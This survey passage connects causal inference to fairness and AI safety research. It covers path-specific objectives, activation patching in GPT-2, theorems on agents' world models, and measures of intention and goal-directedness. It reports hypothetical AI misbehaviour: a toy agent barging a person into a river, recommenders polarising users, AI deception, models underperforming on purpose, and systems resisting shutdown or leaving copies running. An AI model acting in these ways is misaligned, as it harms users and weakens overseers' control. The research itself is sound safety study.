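The counterfactual fairness of Kusner and colleagues treats every influence of a sensitive attribute as a problem. Chiappa and Gillam started from this definition in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (2018), but they thought that gender's influence through the choice of department in the Berkeley admissions case was not unfair. They therefore call a decision fair to a person if it would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair routes only. If every route is marked as unfair, this definition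 becomes counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) notes.

The two methods handle evidence affected by bias differently. Suppose a biased interview lowers women's scores by 5 points, and a particular woman scores 70. Under Nabi and Shpitser's method, the predictor averages over interview scores, so it ignores hers. Chiappa and Gillam instead use the causal model to estimate what she would have scored without the bias, 75, and base the prediction on that. The second method keeps more information about her, but it requires the causal model to be right about each individual, not only on average.

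Both methods are open to a problem that Ashurst and colleagues raised in 2022. Training that suppresses an effect along an unfair route can push it onto a route that the designers have marked fair, much as the résumé model came to mark down statistics degrees because women held them. An auditor who checks only the unfair routes will miss this. Researchers still apply path-specific analysis to human decisions, for example in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care* (2025).

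### Training an agent to ignore a route

Fairness researchers study the causal paths from an attribute to a decision, whereas for an agent the worrying paths run from its decision to its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) applies the same quantity, the path-specific effect, to these paths. It calls a part of the world *delicate* if designers can't adequately specify what they want from it and an agent that tries to influence it can easily do harm. Political beliefs are an example. Designers don't want to specify which beliefs a recommender should promote, so it is simpler to make sure that the recommender gains nothing by changing them.

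The *path-specific objective* does this by giving the agent credit only for effects that bypass the delicate variables. The designers choose a default action ā and estimate the values Z_ā that the delicate variables would have after it. They then score every candidate action a as if those variables had taken the default values:

$$\text{score}(a) = U_{\pi,\, Z_{\bar a},\, a}$$

Here U is the agent's total reward, and π is the policy that the agent expects to follow afterwards.

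In the recommender example, the delicate variable is the user's opinion, and a natural default is the moderate post. For a moderate user, the objective then gives the same scores as the earlier redesign, which rewarded the system for predicted clicks based on original opinions. The polarising post scores 0.40 and the moderate one 0.50, so the system no longer has an incentive to polarise. The polarising post's total effect is +0.10, but the objective counts only the direct effect of −0.10 and leaves out the +0.20 that comes through opinion. The earlier redesign is a special case of this method.

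But a user who is already polarised clicks the polarising post with probability 0.90 and the moderate one with probability 0.50. The default doesn't change that user's opinion, so the objective still favours showing them the polarising post, even though it removes the incentive to polarise people.

Farquhar and colleagues built a small test that shows a benefit and a limit of this approach. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge that person into the river. An ordinary agent does so and takes the short way. The new objective treats the person's position as the delicate variable and scores each action as if the person were still on the path. This makes the short way worth nothing, so the agent takes the long way. In a second version, the agent makes a random move one time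 in ten, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. It then takes the short way because the path is clear, and its average reward rises to 1.43. With a penalty of 11 for each barge, which the designers would have wanted if they had thought of it, the average is 0.9, against −1 for the ordinary agent.

The second experiment used a simulated recommender from earlier work by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users come back more often when they like what they see, and they grow more interested in whatever the system shows them. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as fair game. They tried three ways of estimating how preferences would have developed by default:

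- a *policy baseline* simulates what would have happened under some other policy that the designers trust, here one that picks articles at random;
- a *state baseline* applies a rule of thumb, here that each user's favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at every step;
- a *fixed state* simply keeps the preferences that users had at the start.

All three slowed the drift in preferences over 100 runs, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 per cent more training time. The policy baseline did slightly better than the others, but none of them stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose at random changed people's preferences somewhat, because every article in this simulation does.

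The main limit of the method is that it only makes the agent indifferent to the delicate variable, and an indifferent agent can still do damage. If moderate users clicked the polarising post with probability 0.55 instead of 0.40, the agent would choose it for its direct appeal, and 40 per cent of them would become polarised as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues call a variable *stable* if unintended influence is unlikely to harm it. They admit that stability is hard to prove, and add that earlier proposals had relied on it implicitly.

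The designers also need a causal graph, a way to observe the delicate variable, and a moral judgement about which variables are delicate. They need a simulator too, because experiments can't measure the effect over more than one step. Suppose that today's post affects whether a user comes back tomorrow, and that coming back affects both tomorrow's clicks and tomorrow's opinions. The objective includes the effect on clicks and excludes the effect on opinions. Clicks must therefore be calculated as if the user had responded to today's post, and opinions as if the same user had responded to the default post. No real user can do both. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl proved in 2005 that experiments can't recover path-specific effects in such cases. The variable that has to take two values at once, here whether the user comes back, is called a *recanting witness*.

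Judging by the citations, this work owed less to fairness research than the resemblance suggests. Farquhar and colleagues cite Pearl's 2001 paper, the 2005 proof and a medical paper on treatment policies that Nabi and Shpitser wrote with Phyllis Kanki, but not Nabi and Shpitser's paper on discrimination or Chiappa's work. They also credit a 2016 post by Taylor on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety research. A year before Nabi and Shpitser's fairness paper, the post proposed that an agent maximise a quantity while ignoring its influence through some channel. But Farquhar's co-authors Carey and Everitt knew the fairness version, because they used it in a paper with Ashurst and Chiappa, which also appeared in 2022 and cites both Nabi and Shpitser's paper and Chiappa's work. Both lines of work draw on Pearl, and by 2022 they had some authors in common.

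### Gender bias inside GPT-2

The second route does start with a fairness question. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues investigated which parts of a language model carry gender bias. They mostly studied GPT-2, a family of models released by OpenAI in 2019 that predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 processes words in layers. Each layer holds a list of numbers for every word, and Vig and colleagues call each number a neuron. Each layer also has attention heads, which pass information from one word to another. The small version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads in total.

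At the time, researchers commonly studied such models in two ways. They could train a second, simpler model to read a property off the neurons, which shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it. Or they could test the model's answers, which shows nothing about its internal workings. Vig and colleagues treated each neuron or attention head as a mediator, like the aspirin, between the input and the output.

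Their example is a sentence that begins "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gives "he" a probability of about 3.1 per cent as the next word and "she" about 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. The intervention replaces "nurse" with "man", and the ratio becomes 31.5 to 2.4, or 13.1. Vig and colleagues measure effects as proportional changes in this ratio, so the total effect is

$$\frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6.$$

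To find the indirect effect through one neuron, they keep "nurse" in the sentence but set that neuron to the value it has when the sentence says "man". If this raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, for example, the indirect effect would be 0.5. To find the direct effect, they change the word to "man" and hold the neuron at its value for "nurse".

To study the neurons, they combined 17 sentence patterns with 169 occupations to make 2,873 sentences. To study the attention heads, they used sentences with two people and a pronoun. The ending the model chooses shows which person it links to "she", and the intervention replaces "she" with "he". The average total effect on the occupation sentences was about 112 for GPT-2 small and 225 for the largest version. It was 0.12 in a copy of GPT-2 small with random weights, so the bias came from training.

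The effects were concentrated in a few places. Changing ten well-chosen heads had as much effect as changing all 144, and the first six chosen were in layers 4 and 5. Changing about 4 per cent of the neurons, mostly in the word representations and the first layer above them, matched the effect of changing all the neurons. Many of the other heads and neurons reduced the effect, so the effects partly cancelled out when the full set was changed.

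Heads and neurons also combined differently. The separate effects of all the heads added up to within about 11 per cent of the effect of changing them together. For the neurons of GPT-2 small, the separate effects added up to 4.0, while changing them all at once had an effect of 112.3. A list of the most important single neurons would therefore explain little about how the bias works. The main patterns held in two other models that, like GPT-2, predict the next word, but results were mixed in three models that fill in missing words.

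Silva's counterexample to counterfactual fairness relied on the fact that nobody can observe the same applicant in two groups. Mediation analysis inside a language model avoids this problem, because one can run the same sentence twice, change a single neuron the second time, and compare the results. The causal graph is also known, because it is the network's own wiring. Vig and colleagues point out that the mediation literature needs its many assumptions because a patient receives only one treatment. However, the counterfactuals from a language model describe the model, not real nurses.

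Vig and colleagues cited the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness as the principle that a biased model violates, and they checked their results with alternative measures from research on fairness to individuals. They took their method from Pearl's 2001 paper and suggested path-specific effects as the next step.

Researchers had intervened inside neural networks before the 2020 paper. *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history and survey of the field by Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), traces the current wave of this work to 2017 and 2018. In one study from that time, Giulianelli and colleagues altered the internal state of a language model to change how it handled subject-verb agreement. Other researchers forced single neurons on or off in image generators. Mueller and colleagues credit the 2020 paper with making the approach more popular and encouraging others to trace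 a behaviour to particular components.

### From bias to facts, circuits and algorithms

The clearest descendant is *causal tracing*. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model keeps a fact such as the city in which the Space Needle stands. They credit Vig and colleagues with showing that mediation analysis suits such questions, and Yonatan Belinkov is an author of both papers. They ran the largest GPT-2 model three times:

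1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence and predicts "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the words "Space Needle", and the model usually fails.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one internal state from the clean run.

The indirect effect of a state is how much the probability of the right answer rises from the second run to the third. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last word of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Meng and colleagues then tested the two kinds of component in each layer separately. At that word, the feed-forward blocks, which process each word on its own, accounted for up to 6.6 points and the attention heads for only 1.6. To check this, they repeated the test with the feed-forward blocks frozen in their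 corrupted state. The early layers lost their effect, which suggests that the effect passes through those blocks. Meng and colleagues note that this tests a path-specific effect.

If the feed-forward blocks store facts, changing a block should change a fact. Meng and colleagues edited a single block to add new associations, for instance that the Space Needle is in Paris. In a test with 10,000 statements, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. But ordinary fine-tuning reached 99.6 per cent, so this figure alone is weak evidence about where the model stores facts. Meng and colleagues put more weight on their finding that the edits carried over to new wordings and left other facts alone, while rival methods did only one of these.

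The general technique is now called *activation patching*. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts it for non-experts, uses an example with two landmarks. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In a third run, it reads the Colosseum sentence with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries at least some of the information that distinguishes the two sentences. A researcher repeats this for every layer and word position and for many pairs of sentences.

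In the best-known result of this kind, Wang and colleagues used patching to find a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small that complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to" with "Anna". The heads have distinct roles, such as noticing the repeated name and copying the other one. Interpretability researchers call such a group a *circuit*.

With *causal abstraction*, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, researchers go beyond listing a network's important parts and test a simple causal model of how it might solve a task. To decide whether a price lies between two limits, for example, the model needs two true-or-false variables, one for each limit. The researchers look for the place in the network that corresponds to each variable, then test the match with *interchange interventions*. They set a variable in the simple model to the value it has for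 another input, and copy the matching activations in the network from that other input. If the simple model and the network give the same answers across many such swaps, the simple model describes what the network does at a coarser level. In 2023, researchers reported such matches between models with two true-or-false variables and Alpaca-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters.

Causal abstraction is probably related to the 2020 bias paper rather than derived from it. Mueller and colleagues list causal abstraction as one of several branches of causal interpretability. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, credit activation patching to both Vig's group and Geiger's group. The field also grew out of efforts to reverse-engineer neural networks, which Mueller and colleagues trace to 1986, when David Rumelhart and co-authors inspected the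 weights of a small network to see what rule it had learned. One influential study in this history examined gender bias, but most later work applied its method to other subjects.

The method appeals to safety researchers because it can distinguish between systems that behave alike for different reasons. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses a request. It may have represented the request as toxic, or it may have reacted to a superficial sign, such as the mention of a demographic group. The first kind of refusal is much more likely to hold up in new situations, but only an intervention on the model's internals can tell the two apart. Reacting to the mention of a demographic group is also the sort of fault that a fairness researcher would look for.

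### What patching measures

By 2026, causal tracing and activation patching were standard tools for locating the activations behind a behaviour, according to *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and says that patching lets researchers make "definitive causal claims". The main drawback it identifies is the amount of computation, because a full search needs a separate run of the model for every component. Researchers therefore use a fast approximation called attribution patching to find candidates, then check those with exact patching.

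Several critics think the claims are less definite than that. Results depend on which pair of sentences researchers compare, how they corrupt the input and how they score the output. *Position* (2026), which argues that interpretability researchers should disclose what their causal claims assume, lists three assumptions behind activation patching. The chosen components must account for all the causal routes, patching must not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant, and the score must reflect the property the researcher cares about. Wang and colleagues, for instance, didn't state that their circuit accounted for all the routes. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) adds that a reported score is an average over a population of tests, so it depends on how the researcher picked the sentences and components.

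Vaidvanathan and colleagues raise a more basic objection, which the imaginary university can illustrate. The indirect effect of gender through the choice of department was −10 points when departments treated applicants as women (the last row of the table compared with the second). When departments treat applicants as men (the third row compared with the first), switching to women's choices lowers the admission rate from 50 to 30 per cent, an indirect effect of −20 points. Both calculations are correct. They differ because applying to the easy department raises applicants' chances less when it treats them as women. The 10-point difference is an *interaction* between the two routes and can't be assigned to either one alone.

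The same thing happens in patching, which also has two starting points. *Denoising* starts from the corrupted run and restores one component, as Meng and colleagues did. *Noising* starts from the clean run and corrupts one component, and is now the usual choice. Write a for the clean input and a′ for the corrupted one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that noising measures what denoising measures plus the interaction

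$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a').$$

For the university this is 25 − 30 − 35 + 50, or 10. The interaction is hard to avoid in a transformer such as GPT-2. Each layer adds its results to a running total that later layers read, so information can always get around any one component. This is the same problem as the recanting witness of 2005. The interaction is small when the two inputs barely differ, or when the later layers respond nearly linearly to changes.

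To see how much this matters, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads of several models by each measure and compared the rankings. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 no relation. For a task on singular and plural verbs, where the two sentences differ by one word, the correlation was 0.996 in GPT-2 small. For the task of naming the right person, it was 0.919 when the two sentences had the names swapped and 0.509 when they differed more. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for the sentences that differed more was only 0.15, so a researcher listing the most important heads would have published a very different list by starting from the other run.

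In their 2020 paper on gender bias, Vig and colleagues assumed that there was no interaction, and their data on heads supported this. Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain that changing "she" to "he" is a tiny edit, which left little room for an interaction. Yet on the gender-bias task they took from that paper, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.603.

Neither starting point finds every head that matters. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found includes backup heads, which take over when the heads that normally copy the name are disabled. Noising gives the backups low scores because the main heads are still working when the researcher corrupts the backups. Denoising misses other heads, such as those that detect a repeated name, because they matter only when further heads are also active. The effect of corrupting a group of heads is also hard to predict from their individual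 scores. Corrupting all 144 heads of GPT-2 small hurt its performance less than corrupting only the 26 heads in the circuit.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues recommend that researchers who use patching also measure and report the interaction, since a large value is a sign that a ranking depends on the chosen sentences or misses parts that work only in combination. They also examined the models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Many of these are small transformers compiled from a known program, so the correct circuit is known. In 99 of 129 such models, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input. A method can therefore do well on these tests and still give misleading results on a model that learned from data.

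## What has the causal work established since, and where does it fall short?

Incentive analysis and path-specific objectives both require someone to draw a causal diagram first. Carey gives this as one reason why only a handful of projects had put the incentive concepts to practical use by 2024. To keep a recommender from shifting its users' opinions, for example, the designers must know either how the system itself models that influence or how opinions would develop without it. Most leading AI systems have no explicit causal model, and data on users can be expensive. The practical uses Carey lists include Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, a 2024 paper in which Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors applied a behavioural version of the instrumental control incentive to language models, and some proposals for measuring manipulation and auditing AI systems.

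Researchers at Google DeepMind have since proved results that suggest a way round the problem. If an AI system copes well with enough changes in its environment, it must have learned how that environment works, and an observer could in principle recover that knowledge from its choices.

### Reading a causal model off an agent's choices

Pearl and others have argued that human-level AI needs causal reasoning. But some AI systems adapt to many tasks even though nobody built causal reasoning into them. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) asked whether such systems must have learned a causal model anyway.

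A bet on Carey's lawn shows how their proof works. The sprinkler is on half the time, and the grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when it is on and 0.1 when it is off. An agent that knows this bets on whether the grass is healthy, and wins 1 if it is right. A watcher who knows nothing about the lawn tries to learn about it from the bets alone. Before each bet, the watcher announces a lottery: with probability q the sprinkler will run, and otherwise someone will kill the grass. The chance of healthy grass is then 0.9q, so the agent bets on "healthy" only if q is above about 0.556. The watcher varies q, sees the agent switch at that value, and divides 0.5 by it to get 0.9, the probability that the grass is healthy when the sprinkler is on.

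To find the other probability, the watcher announces that the sprinkler will stay off with probability q and that otherwise someone will lay healthy turf. The chance of healthy grass is then 1 − 0.9q. The agent again switches bets at q = 0.556, so the watcher can work out that the grass has a 0.1 chance of being healthy when the sprinkler is off. Since the two probabilities differ, the sprinkler affects the grass. When nobody touches the lawn, the agent is indifferent between the two bets, so the watcher can infer that the sprinkler is on half the time, which completes the causal model.

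Richens and Everitt prove this for causal influence diagrams with one decision and one utility. The changes they consider are interventions on any variable in the environment, including lotteries over interventions. They assume that the agent knows what has changed and that the observer knows the utility. If the agent chooses optimally after every such change, its choices determine the causal diagram and the probabilities of everything upstream of its utility, even variables it never observes. According to a *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* on the Alignment Forum, the agent can keep its utility high only if it knows how the direct causes of utility work, then what affects those causes, and so on upstream.

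The proof fails only for finely tuned environments. For example, if a variable changes how widely some quantity varies but not its average, and only the average matters to the agent, the agent's choices reveal nothing about that variable.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also allow some *regret*, which is how much less utility an agent expects than an optimal one would. If regret can reach 0.02 per bet, the bettor may switch anywhere between 0.544 and 0.567, and the watcher can only tell that the 0.9 lies between 0.88 and 0.92. With regret up to 0.1, that range is 0.82 to 1. In general, the error grows in proportion to regret while regret is small, and the recovered diagram may lack weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to choose well after such changes.

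One consequence is that if a system learns only from records, and those records don't reveal which way the causation runs, no learning method can guarantee good decisions after arbitrary changes to the lawn. Richens and Everitt also address critics who think causal definitions of fairness and safety are impractical because causal models are hard to learn. They reply that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned such a model, so designers could try to obtain it from the agent.

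The 2024 proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment, which excludes recommender systems and most other agents that worry safety researchers. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction, so its result covers, for example, a robot that moves around an industrial plant and uses tools.

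### Agents with long sequences of goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, kept the environment fixed and varied the goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can observe all of them, and it can reach any state from any other. The transition probabilities never change. A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer.

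The observer again learns from choices between two options. Suppose a bent coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and an agent can bet that it will land heads at most k times in ten tosses, or more than k times. A perfect bettor prefers "more than k" until k reaches 7. From that switch, the observer can conclude that the probability of heads is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred tosses, the switch comes at 70 and the range shrinks to between 0.694 and 0.704, so the observer learns more from longer goals.

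Write P for the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ for the observer's estimate. Let δ be the agent's failure rate compared with the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.25 with ten subgoals and 0.07 with a hundred. Even an agent with δ = 0.9 can't be off by more than 0.07 if it maintains that performance over a thousand subgoals. The bound is less informative for rare events, which is a weakness for safety work because many accidents are rare. If P is 0.001, the bound for δ = 0.1 and a hundred subgoals is about 0.005, or five times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about the event.

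The result also depends on the agent looking ahead. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next step can choose optimally without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

They tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from recorded sequences of random actions, and those trained on longer recordings could handle longer goals. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. But the average error of the recovered model was low, and it shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate in the formula. This suggests that the method can work even when the theorem's assumptions don't hold, though a 20-state environment is much simpler than the world a language model operates in.

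The theorem shows that the agent's choices contain a model of the environment, not that the agent uses that model to plan. It also requires the agent to have less causal knowledge than the 2024 result does. When one feature of the environment causes another at the same moment, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which causes which, as long as the environment doesn't change. It may need to know once somebody alters either feature. Coping with new environments therefore requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

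Richens and colleagues' method needs only the agent's choices, so an outsider without access to a network's weights could use it. They contrast it with interpretability research that alters a representation inside a network and checks that the network's behaviour changes to match. In their view, this test risks circular reasoning, because an agent that adapts correctly to such interventions must already have a causal model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) continues the search for theorems of this kind, focusing on robust decisions under uncertainty.

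Carey welcomed the 2024 theorem as an answer to the missing diagram but gave three reasons why it was incomplete. Real systems don't cope with every possible change, so they need not have a full causal model. If they do have one, it may be spread over thousands or millions of weights, where designers can't easily read or change it. Rebuilding a system to remove a bad incentive may also make it perform worse.

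The 2025 work weakens the first two objections without removing them. The proof requires an agent to be good at only a small set of goals, and the observer doesn't have to search the weights. But none of these papers shows that the method works on a leading AI system. Carey recommended testing whether such systems have causal models at all, as researchers had begun to do with board games. In one study that Richens and Everitt describe, a network that had learned to predict legal moves in Othello represented the state of the board. When researchers changed this representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike those in its training.

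### What behaviour can't reveal

An observer who can't alter the environment at will learns much less. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer who sees an AI system's behaviour in training can predict about its choices in other environments. They assume that the system acts as if it had a causal model and chose whatever that model rates best, and that it is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the training environment are correct.

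Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient. Some of them have a particular blood pressure level, which a second drug will later produce in everyone:

| Patient type | Already has that level | Recovers on A | Recovers on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | no | yes |
| 3 | no | yes | no |
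| 4 | yes | yes | yes |
| 5 | no | no | no |

Now the hospital gives everyone the second drug. Nothing changes for types 1 and 4, but the AI learned nothing in training about how types 2, 3 and 5 respond at the new level. It might believe that none of these three would recover on A and two would recover on B. It would then expect recovery rates of 20 per cent on A and 80 per cent on B, and choose B. Or it might believe that all three would recover on A and none on B. It would then expect rates of 80 per cent on A and 40 per cent on B, and choose A. Both beliefs fit the training data perfectly, so an observer can't tell which treatment the AI will choose.

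Bellot and colleagues work out exactly when an observer can rule out a choice. In the example, the AI could believe that B's recovery rate is anywhere from 40 points lower to 80 points higher than A's. But suppose that nine in ten patients on each treatment had the new blood pressure level in training. Of the patients on B, 80 per cent had that level and recovered, compared with 30 per cent of those on A. The remaining tenth could change B's 50-point lead by at most 10 points, so the AI would certainly choose B. Predictions are safer when the new situation resembles common situations in training, and observing the AI in several environments also helps. The observer can't rule out any choice if they know only that some variable will behave differently, but not how.

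All of these predictions assume that the AI is pursuing the outcome that the observer measures. It may instead have learned a substitute, such as its own notion of health. Bellot and colleagues show that the observer can still draw some conclusions if the substitute is closely related to the measured outcome. If the AI regards at least 90 per cent of the patients who recover as healthy, its view of B's advantage could lie anywhere from −64 to +82 points. If no relation between the substitute and the measured outcome is known, the observer can conclude nothing.

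The results for fairness are worse. Bellot and colleagues define a version of counterfactual fairness for the AI's own beliefs. An AI is fair in this sense if it would expect the same outcome for a person had that person belonged to a different group. They prove that the difference in expected outcomes could be zero whatever the AI does, so behaviour can never prove that a system intends to be unfair. Large differences also always remain possible, so behaviour can't show that the system is even close to fair. The same problem made Silva's ρ impossible to estimate, but here it concerns what the AI believes.

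Beliefs about harm are easier to narrow down. Suppose 60 per cent of patients recover on a standard treatment and 50 per cent on the one the AI chooses. Then between 10 and 50 per cent of patients would have recovered only on the standard treatment. If the AI is grounded, its belief about the share of patients it harms must lie in that range.

### Agents, intentions and deception

The theorems assume that a system is an agent, but causal models can also help decide whether it is one. Richens and Everitt, drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett and a 2023 paper by Kenton and co-authors, call a system an agent if it chooses actions to achieve some outcome and would choose differently if it knew that their consequences had changed. A gardener who would turn off a sprinkler on grass that prefers dry soil is an agent, but a sprinkler controlled by a coin toss is not, because it would run just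 as often on that grass. This distinction also matters for discovering causal diagrams from data. Many methods for doing so assume that changing how one variable works does not change how the others work, which amounts to assuming that there are no agents.

*Intention* has a more demanding definition. Carey builds on one by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, and applies it to a causal model of what the agent believes. Suppose that an agent prefers one policy, π\*, to an alternative, π′. There are two ways to check whether it intends to influence a variable:

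- *Additive intent* means that the alternative would be at least as good if the variable took the value that it has under π\*.
- *Subtractive intent* means that π\* would be no better than the alternative if the variable took the value that it has under π′.

If several variables are necessary to make up the difference, the agent intends to influence all of them.

The two versions give different results for the recommender. Without its effect on the user's opinion, the polarising post would score 0.40 instead of 0.60, below the moderate post's 0.50, so the recommender has a subtractive intent to change the opinion. It has no additive intent to do so, because users click the moderate post with probability 0.50 whatever they think, and giving that post the same effect on opinion wouldn't raise its score. Carey proves that the additive version matches the definition of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner.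 Under their definition, then, the recommender doesn't intend to change anyone's opinion, although it chooses the polarising post only because of that change.

Deception ordinarily means intentionally causing someone to hold a false belief. A causal account of deception therefore has to define intention and say what the system believes, since a system that passes on a falsehood it believes isn't deceiving anyone. Carey reports that Ward and co-authors started from the incentive framework in their 2023 analysis of deception. The limits that Bellot and colleagues found apply here too, because an observer who can't tell which causal model guides a system may also be unable to tell what it intends or believes.

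### Measuring goal-directedness

Intention is defined by comparing one policy with another. In 2024, Matt MacDermott, Everitt and co-authors proposed a measure of how far a system pursues a goal at all. They define a decision as *goal-directed* towards a utility function to the extent that assuming it maximises that function predicts it well. Their example is a mouse in a maze with cheese. Suppose that at each junction the mouse can turn towards the cheese or away from it. One can score the assumption that it wants cheese by how much better this predicts its turns than a coin toss does. A mouse that turns at random scores 0, one that turns towards the cheese nine times in ten scores about 0.53 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit.

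Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. Some of their objections are technical. If the maze contains no cheese, or if the agent is a stone that can't move, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any. MacDermott and co-authors had already proved that a system is never goal-directed towards something it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that this may deal with the stone, but they think the case of a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns is less clear, because the answer depends on how the researcher draws the model.

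A related problem is to distinguish an agent that doesn't want something from one that can't get it. In 2025, Everitt, Cristina Garbacea and co-authors designed tests that try to do this for language models. They measured a model's relevant capabilities in controlled settings, worked out the best result a model with those capabilities could achieve, and compared this with the model's actual result. Suppose a task has three steps and a model can complete each one 80 per cent of the time. If it tried its best, it would complete the whole task about 51 per cent of the time, so a success rate of 35 per cent would suggest that it wasn't fully using its abilities. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that this approach could in theory answer their technical objections.

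Their conceptual objections are harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or just food. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. All of these goals would lead to the same run through the maze. The medical AI posed a similar problem, because its behaviour in training fitted two different beliefs. Telling the mouse's goals apart requires changing the situation, for example by swapping the cheese for something else. A high score for cheese is therefore weak evidence of what the mouse will do in a maze without any.

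Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the measure treats everything other than the agent as a passive environment. If two mice race for the same cheese, what each should do depends on what the other will do and what it thinks the other is thinking. Researchers have extended influence diagrams to several agents, but the computation needed to solve them grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

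Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the network doesn't settle the matter either. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera had trained classifiers to detect goal-directedness from a model's activations. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, which Rajcic and Søgaard take as evidence that networks don't store goals in any standard form. But the experiment is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera, who used activations rather than weights, and Rajcic and Søgaard concede that a different kind of classifier might succeed.

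They conclude that a score describes how well a model fits a system, rather than a property of the system, and they would prefer to watch how agents behave in realistic simulations. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because they are open to using the measures as rough tools if researchers spell out the assumptions, and Bellot and colleagues say that their causal models represent an AI's decisions without making any claim about how it actually thinks. The remaining objection is practical. A safety researcher needs to know which of several similar goals a system will pursue in a new situation, and can't tell from the score alone.

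### Strength, shutdown and quantities that no experiment can measure

Carey's other main criticisms concern the incentive definitions. The graphical criteria don't show how strong an incentive is. Carey ran into this limit while studying shutdown. Besides ignoring the shutdown button, an AI system might influence whether its overseer presses it, or leave copies of itself running afterwards. Carey proved that a system won't harm the overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant. As with the response incentive on the button, a diagram can't show whether these conditions hold. Another open problem is how to give the system an incentive to tell overseers everything they need to stay vigilant.

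Carey therefore advises researchers to start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, rather than develop the concepts first and look for uses later. For example, if the problem is getting an AI system to explain its decisions, response incentives could show which observations would change an optimal decision, but not by how much. They also have no bearing on whether the system can explain itself.

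The criterion for whether an observation is useful is complete for agents that make one decision, and Carey tried to extend it to agents that make several. This is difficult because such an agent can encode an early observation in an intermediate choice and read it back later. Removing the observation from the final decision then doesn't hurt the agent's performance, although the diagram suggests that it might. Carey proved that observations can be useful in many more diagrams than earlier proofs covered, but left the general case open.

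Other researchers are extending the diagrams for reasons unrelated to shutdown. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, adapt them to decisions that recur over time, mainly for economics and the design of computing systems. In one example, a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods. Only the savings connect the periods, so one can solve the second period first and use the result to solve the first. Their models can also include limits on what an agent may choose and on what it remembers.

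Carey's last criticism concerns counterfactuals like those in the example of the two lawns that no experiment could tell apart. The definitions of response incentives and instrumental control incentives use such counterfactuals, so experiments alone can't always measure how strong these incentives are. Recovering a causal model from an agent wouldn't help either, because the 2024 theorem covers only the effects of interventions, and Carey sees little reason to expect agents to know the answers to questions about situations that can't occur. Carey suggests that researchers either add assumptions about which variables are independent or find definitions that are easier to test. The criticism doesn't affect what the arrows alone can rule out, because that requires no measurement.

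## How did causal inference researchers come to work on safety?

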